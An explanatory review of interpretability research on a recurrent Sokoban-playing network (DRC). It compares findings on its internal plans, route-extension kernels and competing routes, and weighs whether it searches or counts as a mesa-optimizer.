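Most of the evidence about value iteration networks (VINs) and gated path planning networks (GPPNs) comes from accuracy scores. Researchers have traced, down to individual kernels, how a related network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban builds a route, but they still describe the network in different ways. One paper tentatively concludes that it does not search, another that it learned something close to bidirectional search, and a third that it is a mesa-optimizer.

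### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares. The agent gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

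Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and called it DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Like a GPPN, it runs an LSTM in every square and uses convolutions to pass information between neighbouring squares. The version that later papers study, DRC(3,3), has three such layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each layer has 3×3 kernels and 32 channels.

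Unlike a GPPN, the DRC network keeps its memory from one move to the next, so a plan can keep developing while the agent walks. It also sends information directly across the map by giving every square, at each step, a mix of each channel's average and maximum over the whole grid. This mix can indicate that something is happening elsewhere, but not where.

The designers did not build a planning algorithm into the network. It has no reward map, no fixed comparison of actions in each square and no model of the game's rules. It learned by trial and error, and Guez and colleagues inferred that it had learned to plan because it needed relatively little training data, coped with unfamiliar levels, and solved more of them when it had more time to compute.

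To give the network more time, a program repeatedly feeds it the opening position and ignores the moves it outputs. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these "thinking steps" raise the solve rate by 4.7%, and that the rate drops slightly beyond 16 steps.

### A plan, but no sign of a search

Taufeeque's team, mostly from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, trained its own DRC network for about 2 billion steps. By the team's definition, a network searches if it produces more than one plan, whether finished or not, predicts how well each would turn out and picks the best. Under this definition, a network can have a plan without searching for it.

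The researchers used probes to find the plan. Probes are simple statistical models that learn to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The most useful one predicted, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's activity to make the probe predict a different direction. The agent followed the edit in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, the agent followed at least one in 82.5% of cases.

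The plan grew longer and more accurate with extra thinking steps. This helps explain why the agent often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles. On hard levels, the plan also improved faster during circles than at matching times in other episodes. The agent had apparently learned during training to delay so that the network could compute for longer.

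Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with what they call low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. One reason is that they looked for scores of competing plans and found no sign of them. The network also predicts its total future reward, and if it scored competing routes, those scores might show up in different parts of the grid. The researchers trained another probe to estimate the reward prediction using one square at a time, then checked by eye whether its estimates reflected the values of different plans.

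Single squares accounted for between 41.0% and 79.2% of the variation in the reward output, depending on the layer, while the whole grid accounted for at least 97.7%. An average over the grid did almost as well. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore suspect that the probe was indirectly counting how many squares the agent would step on, a number that almost fully determines the reward.

The other reason is that the number of thinking steps the network needed on a level was only weakly related to the number of positions A* examined. If the network worked like A*, levels where A* examines many positions should also need many thinking steps.

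Neither test rules out search. The value probe learned to predict one number for the whole level, so it could miss scores for individual routes. A* used one heuristic, the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, and different levels would be hard for a search with a different heuristic. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that the network may search with a different heuristic and consider the rest of their evidence compatible with search.

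### Routes that grow from both ends

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) network for 250 million steps and described it differently. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

One probe was trained to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square, and another to predict the direction in which a box would next leave that square. A probe that read a single square of the network's memory had only 160 weights, but it did far better than one that read the map. Letting it also read the eight surrounding squares helped little, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

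Bush and colleagues then plotted the probes' predictions as the network computed. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, so they compare the algorithm to parallel bidirectional search. In one level, the network laid out a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target.

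They take these revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans, and describe this part of the evidence as qualitative. A revised route suggests that the network can detect a bad route, but doesn't show that it scored two routes and kept the better one.

They tested whether the plan controls behaviour by editing the network's memory. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Rotating and reflecting the levels gave 200 of each kind. They edited the memory so that it represented the squares of the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the next move. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

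| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained edits worked much better than the random ones, so the agent acts on the plan that the probes find. That is compatible with the FAR.AI paper, which also found a plan that drives behaviour. The edits don't show whether the network compares plans, because the experimenters chose the route.

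Du and Chung (2026) revisited the question in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, published in October. Chung also co-wrote the 2025 paper. They gave AI research agents the game and a trained network, but withheld the published findings and turned off internet access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of 11 findings from the 2025 paper. They did best at locating information about future moves, and they failed to discover that the network plans from both ends. This failure is weak evidence against the bidirectional account, because the agents also struggled to design effective interventions. The results suggest that the plan is easier to find than the algorithm that builds it.

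### Reading the algorithm from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went back to the FAR.AI network and worked out much of its algorithm from its weights. They found that the plan is visible without probes. In what they call path channels, strong activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction when it gets there. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Of the other 37, 21 have no clear meaning, and the rest hold information such as the next move and the positions of the targets.

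To test this classification, the researchers stopped some channels from carrying information over several steps, while still letting the network recompute them from a single view of the map. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The long-term plan is therefore stored mainly in the path channels, although the others contribute something.

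The kernels that connect these channels extend routes. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a row and its target is square 7, so the agent has to push it right once from each of squares 1 to 6. In an idealised version, kernels that take the map as input start by marking squares 1 and 6 in a "push right" channel. A forward kernel then copies the activity one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. This marks squares 2 and 5, then squares 3 and 4, so the route is complete after two extensions. Value iteration works only from the goal, so it would need six sweeps to give square 1 a value above zero.

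Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. They are weaker than the straight ones, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the extension kernels as part of a learned model of the game because each one places activity on the square a move leads to.

Walls add negative activity to the path channels, which stops routes from growing through them. The extension kernels also carry this negative activity back along a route. In a 20×20 level built to show the effect, a route growing back from the target reached a fork, went straight on, turned and hit a wall. Negative activity then spread back from the wall towards the fork and weakened that branch until the other one took over. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the network planned to push the box through the wall.

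Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a route had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activity. Making that square's activity positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, which hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, and in 48.9% of cases for short-term channels. They attribute the difference to negative activity having other functions in short-term channels, such as resolving conflicts between directions.

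The two kinds of channel also let the network plan for two boxes that cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channels hold the earlier push, and the long-term channels keep the later one until the first box has gone.

Within the short-term channels, activity for one direction at a square suppresses activity for the others, so the strongest tends to eliminate the rest. The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes appeared at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

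This competition roughly picks out a maximum, so a network of LSTMs can learn to compare actions in each square, as a VIN does by construction. No one yet knows whether a GPPN learns the same thing on mazes.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from different random weights. They labelled the channels automatically and averaged the kernels connecting them. All four had path channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed the full pattern of competition. The averages are less direct evidence than the edits to the first network, but they make it unlikely that the first network's algorithm was an accident of one training run.

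Even for the first network, the account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. All five networks have the same design and play the same game, so other planners may have learned something else.

### Grid squares and game states

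Routes that spread between neighbouring squares look much like value iteration on a map. But the network can't be running exact value iteration on Sokoban, because a square doesn't specify a state of the game, which includes the positions of the agent and all the boxes. One value per square would be enough in a maze with fixed walls, where the agent's position is the whole state.

Four identical boxes can be placed on an open 8×8 floor in 635,376 ways, and the agent can stand on any of the remaining 60 squares, which makes about 38 million states. Even if walls leave only 40 free squares, there are still about 3.3 million. Exact value iteration needs a value for each state, while the network's three layers output 9,600 numbers in total over the full 10×10 grid.

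The shortage of numbers doesn't prove that the network lacks an exact table, since it might store many values in compressed form. The meaning of the path channels is stronger evidence. Suppose a box is two squares to the left of its target. If the way is clear, the agent should push the box right. If another box is immediately to its right, the agent can't, because it can only push one box at a time. An exact table has separate entries for these two situations, but a path channel has one entry for the square, which the network has to revise when the other box moves.

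To push a box right, the agent must stand on its left, so the value of the box's square depends on whether the agent can get there. Even one box on an open 8×8 floor allows 4,032 combinations of box and agent positions. The DRC network handles this in stages, with box channels that connect the boxes to targets and agent channels that connect the agent to the boxes. The agent channels also copy the box routes, shifted to where the agent has to stand.

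The network's reward output estimates the value of one full state, the current one. Value iteration would also need the values of the states that could follow. So if the network propagates values at all, it does so on a simplified problem, in which boxes move across a map and other parts of the network handle most of the interference between boxes. Calling this "approximate value iteration" would leave out much of what makes Sokoban hard.

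### Are the activations values?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) compare the path channels to a Q function, which scores each action in each state, as the VIN's Qₐ(i, j) does for each cell. Targets contribute positive activity and obstacles contribute negative activity, and both spread along routes. Where routes conflict, the network selects the direction with the strongest activity, much as a Bellman update selects the highest-scoring action.

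The paper also lists differences. Activity does not reflect the length of a route, although each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The network usually finds short routes anyway, because routes grow only a few squares at a time and a shorter one tends to connect first. The competition between directions is also biased. For example, in the level with two equally good routes, the weights favoured down over right.

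To separate the effect of a route's length from the effect of connecting first, the researchers built a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They edited the network's initial memory so that each route was missing only its last two squares. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, which had stronger activity when it connected. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter one.

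Exact value iteration would eventually select the shorter route from any starting values. In the edited level, a head start was enough to make the network choose the longer route, which incurs about 0.6 more in step penalties. This result comes from one artificial level, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network converges to the solution of a Bellman equation.

The result is less of a problem for someone who thinks the network searches, because breadth-first search also returns the first route to reach the target, without comparing the lengths of finished routes. Given two partly built routes, each two squares from the target, it too could return the longer one.

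On large maps, the network's activity fades with distance, which limits how far it can plan. In levels with a long zigzag path, it succeeds up to 15×15 and fails on larger sizes. Multiplying the weights of the kernels that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that training on small levels left these kernels too weak to sustain long routes. Although the fading might look like a discount, it didn't make the network prefer the shorter route in the edited level.

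### The mesa-optimizer claim

FAR.AI researchers called the DRC network a mesa-optimizer before anyone had published its mechanism. In a July 2024 post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, they said they had replicated the mesa-optimizer of Guez and colleagues and released it for others to study. Their evidence was behavioural, mainly that the agent did better when given thinking steps and tended to walk in circles.

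One commenter on the post asked what evidence showed that the network used the extra time to plan. The commenter suggested that it might instead be extracting more complex features from the current position, as a deeper network without repetition could, and pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search. Another commenter accepted that the agent seemed to plan but doubted that it would act as if it were maximizing a consistent goal.

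The 2025 paper answers the question about extra time. It shows that routes grow, hit obstacles and change, and that editing them changes what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore claim to have settled, "in the affirmative", whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cite the planning process and a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward because it ignores route length. The word "agentic" distinguishes their claim from earlier work, which argued that transformers optimize a regression loss internally but did not involve an agent that acts.

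But they describe a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, which is looser than the 2019 definition, with its search space and explicit objective. The network comes closer to meeting the search requirement, because it builds alternative partial routes, removes blocked ones and lets the rest compete.

The objective is harder to find. Some channels represent the targets, but their positions come from the map, as the goal does in a VIN. Training added the tendency to connect boxes to targets, which is spread over many kernels. The preference for short routes follows from the speed at which routes grow, so it isn't represented as a score anywhere. In the edited level, activity was stronger for the worse route, which counts against calling its strength a score. A person could reasonably say that the network pursues a goal and still deny that it has an "explicitly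 represented" objective function.

Taufeeque and colleagues' slides for ICLR 2026, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, contain a similar tension. They define search as considering many plans and picking the best according to an evaluation criterion. They then say the network has "sort of a value function" and, in the next line, call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

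None of the three papers reports the DRC agent pursuing a harmful or unintended goal. Given the mechanism, one could look for such a goal in the kernels that start routes at targets and the channels that mark them.

### Which disagreements are about facts

| Question | FAR.AI, 2024 | Bush and colleagues, 2025 | FAR.AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a plan inside the network drive its moves? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
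| Does it hold competing routes at the same time? | No evidence found | Several routes grow in parallel | Yes, in levels built to test this |
| Does it compare them? | No evidence found | Examples suggest that it evaluates them | Directions compete at each square |
| Does it search? | Probably not | Its algorithm resembles search | Yes, from both ends |

The second and third questions are factual, and the two FAR.AI papers studied the same trained network, so differences in method, not training, can explain their different answers. The 2024 probes were trained on data that left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. In the level with two equally good routes, the competition between them was over within two steps. The main probe also gave only one direction for each square, so it couldn't have shown two directions competing at the same square. The later paper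 examined each direction's channel separately and looked at the earliest rounds, which makes it the better guide on this point.

The clearest demonstrations of competing routes come from specially built levels, so it is unclear how often competition decides the route on ordinary ones. Researchers could record both routes whenever two appear and check whether the one with stronger activity would have earned more reward. If it usually would, activity would be a rough evaluation of routes. If activity only reflected which route connected first, the network would be closer to an uninformed search that stops at the first solution.

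The last question is partly about how to define "search", so people who agree on what every kernel in the network does could still answer it differently. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 definition allows partial plans and rough methods of evaluation, so the mechanism they described in 2025 arguably meets it. Someone could reply that evaluating a plan means predicting how much reward it would earn, and that suppressing blocked or weaker routes falls short of this.
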